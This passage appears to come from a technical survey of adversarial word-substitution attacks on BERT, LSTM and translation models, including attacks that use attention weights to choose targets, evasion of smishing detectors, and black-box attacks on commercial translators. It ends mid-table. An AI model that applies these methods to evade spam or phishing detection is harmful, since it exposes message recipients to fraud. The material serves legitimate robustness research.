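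A second version of the attack looks for the replacement word that changes the embedding of the whole sentence least, measured by L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' components). This constraint is meant to prevent edits that reverse the meaning, such as changing "good restaurant" to "bad restaurant".

For comparison, they also chose the word greedily, by blanking out each word in turn and picking the one whose absence changed the output probability most. They then searched for a replacement as before. The three attacks differ only in which word they change, so comparing them shows how much the choice of position matters. If the search runs through the whole vocabulary, the success rate is the share of texts in which putting some word in the chosen position flips the prediction.

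The sentiment classifiers labelled Yelp reviews as positive or negative. BERT had an accuracy of 93.7%, the LSTM 90.7%, and a three-layer BERT without pre-training 87.3%. The second task was entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT had an accuracy of 83.5% and the LSTM 76%. Hsieh and colleagues left out the smaller BERT because it did not learn this task well enough. They attacked 100 test items that all the models had answered correctly.

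### How often the predictions flipped

The table gives success rates in percent, without the embedding limit.

| Word to change | Sentiment, LSTM | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, BERT without pre-training | Entailment, LSTM | Entailment, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention | 62 | 17 | 35 | 78 | 54 |
| Lowest attention | 16 | 11 | 32 | 57 | 53 |
| Greedy selection | 79 | 52 | 53 | 95 | 75 |
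| Every word in turn, synonyms only | 27 | 6 | 15 | 63 | 56 |
| Random word, one random replacement | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 17.8 | 9.2 |

In the LSTM, attention clearly separates more effective target words from less effective ones. Attacking the most attended word flipped the prediction for 46 more reviews than attacking the least attended one, and it succeeded nearly four fifths as often as greedy selection.

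In BERT, attacking the most attended word flipped six more reviews than attacking the least attended one. Both attacks used the same 100 reviews, so a sign test would reach the usual 5% threshold only if all 11 reviews that flipped at the least attended word also flipped at the most attended one. On entailment, the difference was one item, and it reversed with the embedding limit (51% for the highest score, 52% for the lowest). Greedy selection found a weak word in at least 52 of the 100 reviews, but the attention scores didn't identify these words.

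Most of the roughly 20-fold gap between the attention attack's 17% on BERT and the 0.8% for random attacks could come from extra attempts rather than from attention. The random attack makes one swap at one position, and its figure is an average over 100,000 such swaps, while the attention attack keeps trying new words until one works. A fair control would pick a random position and run the same search there. Without that control, the lowest-attention attack is the nearest substitute.

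The attack in the synonym row tries every listed synonym at every position, one word at a time, so it sets an upper limit for any ranking that uses the same synonyms. For BERT on sentiment, that limit is 6%, so most of the 17% must come from replacements not on the synonym list. With a strict synonym list, a good ranking could gain very little.

Many replacements also changed the meaning. The embedding limit changed no success rate by more than three points, which suggests that it mostly affected which successful replacement was chosen and ruled out few of them. When people judged the sentiment of sentences from the greedy attack with the limit, 68.8% of their answers matched the original sentiment for attacks on BERT, but only 52.1% did for attacks on the LSTM, which is close to guessing between two labels. Hsieh and colleagues did not collect ratings for the attention attacks, but those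 attacks used the same replacement rules. If the LSTM's most attended word tends to carry the sentiment, some of the 62% will be cases where the edit removed the sentiment and the model was right to change its answer.

Entailment has the same problem. In one example, the first sentence is "No, I don't know" and the attack changes the second from "Yes, I know" to "Yes, I renovated". BERT's label changes from contradiction to neutral, which is arguably correct for the new pair. If a random word in almost any position can break an entailment, that would also explain why attacking the least attended word worked more than half the time.

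In one review that Hsieh and colleagues print, "I truly enjoyed my visit here", the LSTM and BERT attention scores differ greatly. The LSTM gave "enjoyed" a weight of 0.528, four times as much as any other word. BERT's highest score was 0.228, for "truly", with "enjoyed" at 0.126 and "visit" at 0.118. Greedy selection did not pick the top-ranked word in either model. It flipped BERT's prediction by changing "enjoyed" to "jammed", and the LSTM's by changing "my" to "cello".

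A plausible explanation is the difference in architecture. In the LSTM, attention is the last step that mixes information across positions, so a word with almost no weight there can affect the prediction only through the states at other positions. In BERT, 11 more layers follow the first, and residual connections carry every word past the attention step regardless of its weight. Depth can't be the full explanation, though, because the BERT without pre-training had only three layers and its gap was just three reviews.

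On these numbers, greedy selection is the better choice for an attacker with access to output probabilities, though it needs one extra query per word. *RedHerring Attack* (2025), which targets software for detecting adversarial text, selects words with the greedy method from Hsieh and colleagues rather than with attention scores.

### First layer or last layer

In a footnote, Hsieh and colleagues report also trying attention scores from BERT's last layer. Attacking the most attended word in that layer, with the embedding limit, succeeded less than 10% of the time. The same attack succeeded 17% of the time with first-layer scores, and even attacking the first layer's least attended word succeeded 10% of the time.

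Context mixing is the obvious possible explanation. In Abnar and Zuidema's verb-number experiment, raw attention matched word importance well in the first layer but no longer did in the second, and the correlation stayed between −0.11 and 0.20 up to the fifth. But in their sentiment model, which is closer to the classifiers here, the correlation between raw attention and gradients was only 0.12 even in the first layer, barely better than in the last.

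The most attended token may also have been an attention sink. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that BERT's raw attention has a sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12. It also shows that when a text has more tokens than a value vector has components (64 in BERT), part of the raw attention can have no effect, because some patterns of weights cancel out when the value vectors are mixed. The peak on punctuation disappears when that part is removed. An attack that edits only the most attended token in the last layer may therefore edit a full stop.

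Despite this result, Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, rank words by attention in the final encoder layer. They tested detectors of smishing (phishing by text message) in English and Swahili, including two multilingual pre-trained transformers, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The attack averages the final layer's attention over the heads, takes the top 3, 6 or 10 tokens, and has Google's Gemini model rewrite them by swapping in look-alike characters and misspellings, shifting spaces and punctuation, or translating words between English and Swahili.

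They measured the damage as the relative fall in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed smishing messages and false alarms. Before the attacks, F1 was 0.943 for mBERT and 0.957 for XLM-RoBERTa.

| Relative fall in F1 | mBERT, top 3 | mBERT, top 6 | mBERT, top 10 | XLM-RoBERTa, top 3 | XLM-RoBERTa, top 6 | XLM-RoBERTa, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.233 |
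| Spaces and punctuation | 0.050 | 0.186 | 0.322 | 0.002 | 0.096 | 0.351 |
| Language | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.048 |

The largest drop in F1, 0.351, leaves XLM-RoBERTa at 0.62. If false alarms stayed rare, the model missed more than half of the smishing messages. The test set had only about 71 of these, so the smallest drops in the table amount to a message or two.

These results don't show that attention scores identified the right tokens to attack, because the study had no random-word control. Chiuseni and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the comparison to future work. In a preliminary experiment, they found that untargeted attacks on the same two models lowered F1 by less than 3% at every intensity. This is a loose comparison because they don't break the results down by attack type or establish that the untargeted attacks changed as many tokens. Some targeted attacks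 did no better, including all of those on XLM-RoBERTa's top three tokens. Attacking ten tokens did much more damage, but ten tokens can be a large part of a text message, and the ranking matters less as the attack covers more of the text.

Chiuseni and colleagues suggest that the most intense attacks hurt XLM-RoBERTa more than mBERT because XLM-RoBERTa's attention is more concentrated, which leaves the decisive tokens exposed. Their results fit this explanation poorly. If a few tokens held most of the attention and also decided the prediction, changing the top three should have hurt XLM-RoBERTa more than mBERT. But XLM-RoBERTa lost less in all three types of attack on the top three tokens, and in the character and spacing attacks it did worse than mBERT only when the attack changed ten tokens.

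*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) includes a random-order control. It attacks BERT classifiers by replacing words with synonyms, one after another, until the prediction flips. A separate attention model, trained on different data, ranks the words. On film reviews, random order succeeded 90.5% of the time and changed 13.3% of the words, while attention order succeeded 94.0% of the time and changed 9.3%. The gaps in success rate were similar for restaurant reviews (87.3% random, 91.0% attention) and entailment (88.8% random, 92.4% attention). The number of changed words is the better measure, because an attack that can keep replacing words will eventually reach the weak ones in any order, which keeps the success rates close.

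This is better evidence for attention than any of Hsieh and colleagues' BERT results, and it fits their LSTM result, because the separate model used for reviews was also a recurrent network. Oddly, the attention order took 1.7 to 2 times as many queries to BERT as the random order, although reading another model's attention requires no queries to BERT and the attack changed fewer words. Perhaps the attention-only version still tried synonyms while ranking words, in which case attention may not fully explain the result.

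### The theorem on changing one word

BERT was harder to attack than the LSTM by every method in the sentiment and entailment experiments, and Hsieh and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why. It concerns one self-attention layer with one head. Before the softmax, and leaving out the usual scaling, the score that word $i$ gives to word $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=x_i^T W_Q W_K^T x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the words' embeddings. Suppose an attacker changes word $c$ by adding $\Delta x$ to its embedding. Every other word $i$ still gives the same scores to all the unchanged words, and only its score for word $c$ moves, by

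$$s'_{ic}-s_{ic}=x_i^T z,\qquad z=W_Q W_K^T\,\Delta x$$

The vector $z$ is the same for every $i$. A score moves a lot only if $x_i$ points roughly along $z$, and if the embeddings are well spread out, few of them will. To make this exact, assume that the embeddings are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions and that $\Delta x$ has length at most $\delta$. With $C=\lVert W_Q\rVert\,\lVert W_K\rVert$, the theorem states that

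$$E\,|s'_{ic}-s_{ic}|\le\frac{C\delta}{\sqrt d},\qquad P\big(|s'_{ic}-s_{ic}|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le\frac{C\delta}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}$$

The squared components of a random unit vector sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$, and the vector's component along any fixed direction has an average size of at most $1/\sqrt d$. Multiplying by the length of $z$, which is at most $C\delta$, gives the first bound, and Markov's inequality then gives the second. The printed proof averages the components, which gives zero, when it should average their squares, but the bound still holds. BERT's base version has $d = 768$, so if $C\delta$ were 1, the average change in a score would be at most 0.036, and at most about 7% of scores would move by 0.5 or more.

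The mathematics is sound, but it explains less than it seems to.

- The embeddings in a trained model are not scattered at random. If they all share a component of 0.5 in one direction, and $z$ has length 1 and points the same way, every score moves by 0.5 or so however large $d$ is.
- The bound covers only the scores that other words give to the changed word. The changed word has a new query, so all of its own scores can move. It also has a new value vector, which reaches every other position in proportion to the attention weight there.
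- The comparison with recurrent networks is lopsided. Hsieh and colleagues point out that changing a word alters every later state in a simple recurrent network. But the change also reaches every position in a self-attention layer, and they bound its size only for self-attention. In a recurrent network the effect might fade quickly as well.
- It is a result about one layer. Their own plot for BERT shows a change that touches few positions after the first layer and gradually spreads to the whole sentence.

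They also found that, in the greedy attack with the embedding limit, changing one word moved the LSTM's embeddings by an average of 83% of their length, and BERT's by 56%. This supports the claim that BERT is more stable under that attack, but not necessarily the explanation for its stability.

Later work makes it harder to generalise. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) measured how often a prediction changes when one token does, in small transformers and LSTMs. The transformers learned less sensitive solutions than the LSTMs on artificial functions, but not on real sentiment data. Hsieh and colleagues' random attacks on sentiment classifiers agree with this, as a single random swap changed the LSTM's prediction 1.1% of the time and BERT's 0.8%. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) finds that some bounds on how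 much one input can affect a transformer's output underestimate what transformers can do. These bounds imply that a function that depends only on the first symbol of a sequence should be hard to learn, yet transformers learn it well.

The theorem also doesn't help choose which word to attack, because its bound is the same for every position and doesn't include the attention weight. If anything, it supports ranking words by attention, since a replacement whose scores barely change keeps roughly the old word's weight. The poor results for BERT must then come from something the theorem leaves out, such as the values or the later layers.

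### The translation experiments did not use attention

Hsieh and colleagues ranked words by attention in BERT and LSTM classifiers, neither of which has a decoder. An early version of the survey by Roth and colleagues wrongly describes the attention scores as coming from the first encoder-decoder stack, which suggests that the attack used a translation model. The revised survey refers only to the victim model's layers.

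The paper also includes attacks on translation from English into German, using 200 sentence pairs. In one attack, the attacker tries to make a chosen word appear in the output by changing at most three words of the input. Hsieh and colleagues used greedy selection with the embedding limit because it had been their most successful attack on the classifiers. It worked 27.5% of the time on an LSTM translator and 10.5% of the time on a transformer.

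The other attack picks one word per sentence at random and replaces it with a common typo. BLEU fell from 25.10 to 13.44 for the LSTM and from 34.90 to 26.02 for the transformer, relative drops of 46% and 25%. Both experiments suggest that the transformer is more robust than the LSTM, but neither tests whether its cross-attention weights show which words are worth changing.

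## Sampling positions by cross-attention in neural machine translation

*Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019) uses a translation model's cross-attention to decide which words to change, whereas Hsieh and colleagues attacked a translation model the same year without using its attention. Cheng and colleagues wanted to train models that cope with small changes in the input. In their example, a transformer translated a Chinese sentence as "he is a handicapped person, my daughter is in good health". When they changed "he" to "she" in the input, the output began "one of her handicapped people".

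Their method picks source words at random and uses attention only on the decoder's side. Zeng and Xiong later applied attention to the source sentence to choose which words to attack.

### Attention on the decoder's side

During training, a translation model's decoder normally receives the reference translation, shifted by one place, so the model learns to predict each word after correct ones. When the trained model translates, the decoder receives its own output, including any mistakes. Cheng and colleagues therefore alter some words in both the source and the decoder input, and train the model to produce the unaltered reference translation. The altered source is the attack, and the altered decoder input gives the model practice in recovering from errors.

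Both sides go through the same procedure, called AdvGen:

1. Sample a share of the positions. For Chinese to English, this was 25% of the source words and 50% of the decoder-input words.
2. For each sampled position, list the ten words that a language model rates most probable there. On the decoder's side, the ratings are an equal mix of a language model's and the translation model's own.
3. Use the gradient to pick a harmful word from the list.

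For a source word $x_i$ in sentence $\mathbf{x}$ with reference translation $\mathbf{y}$, the last step is

$$x_i'=\arg\max_{w\in V_i}\cos\big(e(w)-e(x_i),\,g_i\big),\qquad g_i=\nabla_{e(x_i)}\big[-\log P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\big]$$

where $e$ gives a word's embedding, $V_i$ is the list of candidates, and $g_i$ is the direction in which moving the embedding raises the translation loss fastest. The rule picks the candidate whose direction from the original word is closest to $g_i$, but it ignores distance. Suppose $g_i$ points along the first of two axes, and two candidates differ from the original by (0.3, 0.1) and (2, 2). Their cosines are 0.95 and 0.71, so the rule picks the first, although the gradient predicts a much larger rise in the loss for the second. AdvGen can therefore pass over the most damaging word on its own list.

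Every source position has the same chance of being sampled. On the decoder's side, Cheng and colleagues want to alter the words that correspond to the changed source words, and they find these with cross-attention. If $C$ is the set of changed source positions and $M_{ij}$ is the attention weight between source word $i$ and output word $j$, the probability of sampling position $j$ is

$$P(j)=\frac{\sum_{i\in C}M_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_{i\in C}M_{ik}}$$

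In the invented three-word sentence from the section on rankings, source word 2 had weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 from the three output tokens. If AdvGen has changed only that word, it samples the three decoder positions with probabilities of 0.15, 0.46 and 0.38. This use of attention is less demanding than an importance ranking, because the weights only have to show which output words correspond to a source word that has already changed, not how much that word influenced the translation.

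The training raised BLEU by an average of 2.25 points for Chinese to English, with a gain of up to 2.8 on one test set. For English to German, BLEU rose by 1.04 points with the base transformer and 1.61 with a larger one. The models were also more robust to noise. When Cheng and colleagues replaced 15% of the words in the Chinese validation sentences with similar ones, the lead over the standard transformer grew from 2.36 points to 4.18.

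It is unclear how much of this came from attention. The table gives BLEU scores on the Chinese-English validation set as parts of the method were added. It includes the language models because they train together with the translator and share its word embeddings.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 44.59 |
| With language models | 45.08 |
| With language models and altered source | 45.23 |
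| With language models and altered decoder input, random positions | 46.26 |
| With language models and both alterations, decoder positions from attention | 46.95 |

Most of the gain comes from altering the decoder input, which works well with random positions. Cheng and colleagues had to use random positions in that row because the unaltered source had no changed word to trace. The last row adds both the source changes and the attention sampling, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the final 0.69 points.

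*PAEG* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same attention formula in a method that can replace whole phrases, and doesn't compare it with choosing decoder positions at random either. The paper also reports that retraining a model with AdvGen raised its German-to-English BLEU score from 34.20 to 35.25, which supports the training method as a whole. *AdvAug* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to AdvGen, describes AdvGen's altered sentences as unnatural and suboptimal for training. It reports further gains from training on blends of the altered sentences' embeddings.

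### The case for attacking the first output token

Zeng and Xiong kept AdvGen's way of choosing replacements but changed how it samples source positions. They argue that an attacker should change the source words most closely related to the first output token, because an error in that token can spoil the rest of the sentence. The token's cross-attention weights indicate which words these are.

They trained base transformers on 3 million English-Chinese sentence pairs from United Nations documents and 3.9 million English-Japanese pairs from Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, film subtitles and TED talks. Before building the attack, they tested several steps of the argument.

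One test compared noise in the source with noise in the decoder's input, using random positions for both. An attacker can't alter the decoder's input when a model is in use, but altering it can simulate the decoder's own mistakes. The table shows the percentage of words that the model predicted correctly when it received the reference translation, altered or not, as decoder input.

| Altered text | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | English to Japanese | Japanese to English |
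|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16 | 78.76 | 60.35 | 62.30 |
| Decoder input | 61.32 | 64.00 | 52.74 | 52.58 |
| Source | 55.79 | 61.89 | 50.21 | 51.98 |
| Both | 46.55 | 46.55 | 40.63 | 40.78 |

Source noise did more damage in all four directions, though the difference ranged from 5.5 points for English to Chinese to 0.6 for Japanese to English. The test probably understates the effect of a source attack, because the decoder received the correct words even when the attack caused wrong ones. In real use, those wrong words would also become decoder input. When Zeng and Xiong altered both sides, the loss was close to the sum of the separate losses (24.6 points against 25.2 for English to Chinese), so the two kinds of noise seem to do mostly separate damage. The scores of 46.55 for both English to Chinese and Chinese to English may be a coincidence or a copying error.

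### Early and late positions

The next test varied where the noise went. Zeng and Xiong placed ten evenly spaced anchors in each sentence and attacked positions close to one anchor at a time. For an anchor at position $a$, the probability of sampling position $x$ is

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-(x-a)^2}}{\sum_i e^{-(i-a)^2}}$$

When the anchor is in the middle of a sentence, each draw selects the anchor 56% of the time, each of its neighbours 21% of the time, and each position two places away about 1% of the time.

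When noise was added to the decoder's input, word accuracy was lowest with the altered words near the start and rose as they moved towards the end. Zeng and Xiong take this as confirmation that early errors do more harm. But much of the pattern follows from the decoder's mask, which stops each prediction from using later positions. In a translation of 20 tokens, noise in the second decoder input can affect 19 predictions, while noise in the nineteenth can affect only two. Accuracy would therefore rise as the noise moved towards the end even if an altered word did the same small harm to every later prediction. The other decoder inputs also stayed correct, so one wrong prediction could not cause another. The test is good evidence that a wrong word hurts later predictions, but it does not measure how errors build up.

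The source-side test is more informative. Here Zeng and Xiong let the decoder run freely on the test set, so mistakes could spread, and measured BLEU. BLEU was again lowest when the attack hit the front of the sentence, for both English-Chinese and English-Japanese. The mask can't explain this directly, because every encoder position receives information from the whole source sentence.

Their explanation is that words near the start of the source usually correspond to words near the start of the translation. To check this, they measured how much attention the first output token gives to source words around each anchor. As expected, the weights fell from the start of the sentence to the end in both language pairs.

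This measurement could easily miss an attention sink at the end of the sentence. In a sentence of 30 tokens numbered from 0, the last anchor is at position 27, and each draw has about a 1% chance of reaching the final token at position 29. Yet Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found that the last source token received an average of 0.25 of the cross-attention in the final decoder layer on randomly chosen training sentences. That average covers all output tokens, so the share for the first output token may differ. But if the attack's attention weights are similar, a fair number of its draws will land on a full stop or an end-of-sentence token, and changing those may do little.

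### The attack and its results

The attack averages the cross-attention weights for the first output token across heads and samples source positions from the result. Zeng and Xiong don't say which decoder layer the weights come from, which matters because layers differ in how well their weights match source words to target words.

They compared this with two other samplers. One gives every source position the same probability. The other takes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding, scores the word by the absolute value of the gradient's largest component, and samples positions in proportion to the scores. All three attacks used the same replacement step, so the comparison isolates the effect of position selection.

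They then fine-tuned the model on adversarial sentences from each sampler in turn and attacked the resulting models too. The table gives BLEU on the English-Chinese test set, where lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Model | Random positions | Gradient sampling | Attention sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.2 | 22.2 | 17.4 |
| Trained on random-position attacks | 25.0 | 28.9 | 22.2 |
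| Trained on gradient attacks | 23.6 | 28.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on attention attacks | 24.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 |

Attention sampling lowered BLEU the most on every model. On the original model, it lowered the score by 1.8 points more than random sampling and 4.8 more than gradient sampling. The attacks ranked in the same order on that model by BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two sentences, with scores of 83.4 for attention, 83.8 for random and 84.7 for gradient sampling. Attention sampling also gave the lowest BERTScore on every other model except the one trained on attention attacks, which scored 85.8 under the attention attack and 85.7 under the random one.

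The size of the advantage is hard to judge without the model's score on unaltered sentences, which Zeng and Xiong don't give. If it were 40, for example, random sampling would lower it by 20.8 points and attention sampling by 22.6, or about 9% more. Most of the drop would then come from replacing words at all, regardless of their position. A difference of 1.8 BLEU on 2,000 sentences is probably more than chance. Smaller differences in the table, such as the 0.7 between random and attention attacks on the last model, are less certain because the sampling is random and there are no repeated runs. The comparison also covers only one language pair, although Zeng and Xiong had already trained models for English and Japanese.

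There is also no measure of how much of the source meaning survived. AdvGen's language model proposes words that fit the context but may not be synonyms of the originals. In an example from Wan and colleagues, AdvGen replaced the word for "ask" with the word for "require" in a Chinese sentence saying that victims of family violence may ask the police for help. If attention sampling picks content words more often than random sampling does, some of its extra damage could come from changing what the sentence means. Under Michel and colleagues' criterion, that part of the damage would not count in the attack's favour.

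Training on attention attacks gave the best protection against them, with a BLEU of 23.3, compared with 22.2 for training on random positions. But the model trained on random positions scored higher against the other two attacks and had the best average over all three, 25.4 compared with 25.0. Which training is better depends on whether the defender cares more about the worst case or about a mixture of attacks.

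The weakness of gradient sampling surprised Zeng and Xiong, who suggest that the largest component of a gradient may not measure a word's importance. Training on gradient attacks also protected less well than training on random ones against all three attacks. In training by Wan and colleagues, however, choosing the source positions with the largest gradients gave 0.2 to 0.3 BLEU more than choosing random positions. Unlike Zeng and Xiong, they used the gradient's Euclidean length, took the top positions instead of sampling, and replaced phrases. They were also looking for useful training examples, which need not be the most damaging ones.

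AdvGen's sampling method may be part of the problem. It treats the sampled positions as a set, so if the sampler can draw the same position twice, a distribution concentrated on a few words will change fewer words than a uniform one. Zeng and Xiong don't report how many words each attack changed. Repeated draws could have weakened both the gradient attack and the attention attack. If they weakened the latter, the attention attack's advantage over random sampling would be larger if each attack changed the same number of words.

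### How far early errors spread

Zeng and Xiong's argument depends on early mistakes doing lasting harm. Wu, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), using transformers on some of the same language pairs. They compared ordinary decoding, in which the model continues from its own output, with decoding in which it always receives the correct preceding words. If errors accumulate, the correct words should help most in the half of the sentence that the model generates second. They also trained models to generate from right to left by reversing the target sentences.

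| BLEU gained from correct preceding words | Half written first | Half written second |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, left to right | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| English to Chinese, right to left | 1.77 | 2.82 |
| English to Japanese, left to right | 2.01 | 2.82 |
| English to Japanese, right to left | 1.35 | 1.50 |

The gain was always larger in the second half, including between English and German. Errors do spread, but the extra gain in these four cases is only 0.15 to 1.05 BLEU, and Wu and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the effect. For English to Chinese, the left half of the translation was more accurate than the right half even when the model wrote it last. They attribute this mainly to the structure of the language. English and, less clearly, Chinese tend to put the main element of a phrase or sentence before its modifiers, which makes the left part more predictable. Japanese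 does the reverse, and the right half of Japanese translations scored higher in both decoding directions.

These results suggest another possible reason why attacks on early source words lower BLEU. If the front of a Chinese translation is usually more accurate, an attack there can spoil more correct words. This explanation fits Japanese poorly. The right half of a Japanese translation is more accurate, but Zeng and Xiong still found that attacks near the front of the English sentence did the most damage. Error propagation, or some other special sensitivity to the start of the source, would explain the results in both languages.

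Studies of text generation in general disagree about how much errors accumulate. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, conclude that errors do accumulate and lower the quality of the text. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on correct preceding words and generating from the model's own. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that language models can partly recover from a bad beginning, and that the loss of quality does not grow as the beginning gets longer. A translation decoder has an additional means of recovery because it receives the source at every step, but under an attack that source contains the altered word.

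The most direct test, which none of these experiments included, would be to replace only the first output token with a plausible wrong one, let the model finish the sentence from the unaltered source, and score the remaining words. The test could then be repeated at later positions, scoring the same number of following words each time, so that an early mistake doesn't seem to do more lasting harm just because more words follow it.

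### Position or attention

Zeng and Xiong found that changing early source words does more damage, and that the first output token attends mostly to early source words. Unlike random sampling, their attack uses each sentence's attention weights, and it therefore changes more words near the front. Either difference could explain the lower BLEU.

Position alone could make a sampler seem better at identifying important words. Suppose that changing any word in the first half of a sentence lowers BLEU by 3 points, that changing any word in the second half lowers it by 1, and that nothing else about the words matters. Random sampling then lowers BLEU by 2 points on average. A sampler that takes 80% of its draws from the first half lowers it by 2.6, although it uses no information about individual words.

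Research on hallucinations (fluent translations that have little or nothing to do with the source) gives independent reasons to suspect that a token's position affects how much damage it does. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) inserted an unknown token at different positions in 200 Romanian sentences that their model had translated well. They did not use attention weights to choose the positions. The token did less damage when it appeared later in the sentence. A common Romanian word did less damage than the unknown token, and the unknown token affected an Estonian-English model much less, so the size of the effect depends on both the model and the inserted token.

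Other researchers routinely use the start of the sentence. Raunak and colleagues insert words only there, because Lee and colleagues had found it the most reliable place to trigger hallucinations. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes the same technique for English to Chinese, the language pair in Zeng and Xiong's main comparison.

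However, the technique is far from reliable on typical sentences. Raunak and colleagues placed each of 30 common words in front of 100 training sentences that their model had largely memorised and 100 other training sentences. At least one of the words produced a hallucination in 51 of the largely memorised sentences, but in only one of the others. Inserting a word also moves every later word along by one place, whereas replacing a word does not. These studies make a position effect plausible, but they can't show how much of the 1.8-point advantage it explains.

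The missing control is a sampler with the same preference for early positions but no information about the sentence being attacked. One way to build it is to group the test sentences by length and give each sentence the first-token attention weights of another sentence in its group. For example, if one 20-token sentence has most of its weight on its third word, another 20-token sentence will have most of its draws at that position. Swapping the weights preserves both the preference for early positions and the concentration of the distributions, so the number of repeated draws stays about the same. Averaging the weights over many sentences would flatten them, which would again confuse the effect of which positions are drawn with the effect of how often draws repeat.

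If swapped weights brought BLEU down to about 17.5, nearly all of the advantage over random sampling would come from position. If BLEU stayed near 19, the advantage would come from the link between the weights and the actual words. A result in between would show roughly how much each contributes. The experiment only requires running the same attack again with the existing model, and several runs with different random draws would also provide the missing estimate of variation.

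A baseline that samples only from the first few words would be even simpler and would test whether an attacker needs the attention weights, which is a more practical question. If changing those words works as well, the attacker has no reason to read the weights, even if they contain useful information.

A separate test could use the attention weights for the fifth or tenth output token instead of the first, with swapped weights as the control in each case. By Zeng and Xiong's argument, the advantage over swapped weights should shrink for later tokens, because a mistake there has less output left to affect. If the advantage stayed the same, the attention weights would still identify influential words, but the spread of errors would not explain the advantage.

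The right-to-left models of Wu and colleagues, which write the end of the translation first, could be used to test whether early output errors explain why the start of the source is sensitive. If they do, a right-to-left model translating English into Chinese should be most vulnerable to changes near the end of the source sentence. If the start is sensitive for some other reason, it should remain the most vulnerable place. The experimenter would have to remove the final full stop or begin with the next token, because the first output would otherwise nearly always be a full stop, which is easy to predict and carries little information about the sentence.

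### Other decoders and closed models

Zeng and Xiong limit their attack to models that generate text from left to right. They expect it to fail on non-autoregressive models, which produce all the output words at once, and on models that fill in words in an arbitrary order, but they test neither kind. Their reasoning is sound for the spread of errors, since a model that produces every word at once can't build on an earlier mistake. But if the start of the source is a weak point for a different reason, the attack could still do some damage to these models.

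For black-box attacks, Zeng and Xiong suggest as future work replacing the attention weights with word alignments from older statistical translation systems. These systems learn which words tend to correspond from pairs of translated sentences. An attacker could submit a sentence, receive the translation, and use such a system to find the source word aligned with the first output word. This avoids attention sinks and the choice of layer and head, but alignment is still only a proxy for a word's influence. The position-only baseline would matter even more here, because an attacker can change the first few words of a sentence without an alignment system or access to the victim's weights.

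## Attacking closed translation and captioning systems with another model's attention

An attacker who can't see a commercial translator's attention weights can train a separate translation model and use that model's attention instead of word alignments. Ni and colleagues did this to attack Google's and Baidu's translators, changing one to five words of an English sentence to spoil its Chinese translation. Two years later, a University of Technology Sydney group that included some of the same researchers used a captioning model's attention to decide which pixels of a photograph to change.

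A surrogate's attention weights can help only if the victim also depends on the words the surrogate attends to. The two models don't have to work alike. For example, if most translation models are sensitive to changes in nouns and verbs, any model that gives those words high weights can serve as the surrogate.

### The hybrid attack

The Hybrid Attentive Attack uses four models, none of which is the victim. The attacker goes through these steps for each sentence:

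1. Translate the English sentence with the surrogate, a two-layer LSTM with one cross-attention layer, and add up the weight that each English word receives over all the output words.
2. Run BERT on the English sentence and add up the self-attention that each word receives from all the words.
3. Combine the two sums into one score per word.
4. Mask the highest-scoring words and have RoBERTa-large, a language model trained to fill in missing words, propose several complete sentences.
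5. Keep the proposal closest in meaning to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which turns sentences into vectors.

The score for word $i$ is

$$H_i=(1-\lambda)A_i+\lambda B_i,\qquad A_i=\sum_j a_{ij},\qquad B_i=\sum_j b_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the LSTM's cross-attention weight on word $i$ at output word $j$, and $b_{ij}$ is the weight that BERT gives word $i$ when it updates position $j$. The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the ranking uses only cross-attention, and at 1 only self-attention. Ni and colleagues include self-attention because they expect a translation to suffer when an edit disturbs the relations between the English words. They don't say which of BERT's 144 heads supply the weights, a choice that made a large difference in Hsieh and colleagues' attacks on BERT.

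Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the attacker can build the altered sentence without querying the victim model, whereas greedy selection needs one query per word. The replacement step doesn't use the victim model either, and it favours small changes in meaning over damaging ones, so the attack is a fairly good test of position selection.

Ni and colleagues trained the LSTM on 668,000 English-Chinese sentence pairs. Three quarters of these were film and television subtitles, with an average length of eight words. The test sentences were longer and came from different kinds of text. Two sets of 6,000 came from Wikipedia and were prepared for the 2020 WMT translation conference, and another 1,000 came from news articles. The attacks targeted Google Cloud Translation, Baidu's translation service and an academic model from Helsinki.

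### Results on the three translators

The table gives the results for the first Wikipedia set, averaged over one to five changed words. The relative fall in BLEU, in percent, is what Michel and colleagues call $d_{tgt}$. The next column gives the same measure with USE similarity in place of BLEU. The last column adds the USE fall to the source similarity. A value above 100 in that column would count as a success under Michel and colleagues' criterion.

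| Victim and ranking | Fall in BLEU | Fall in USE similarity | Source similarity (USE) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
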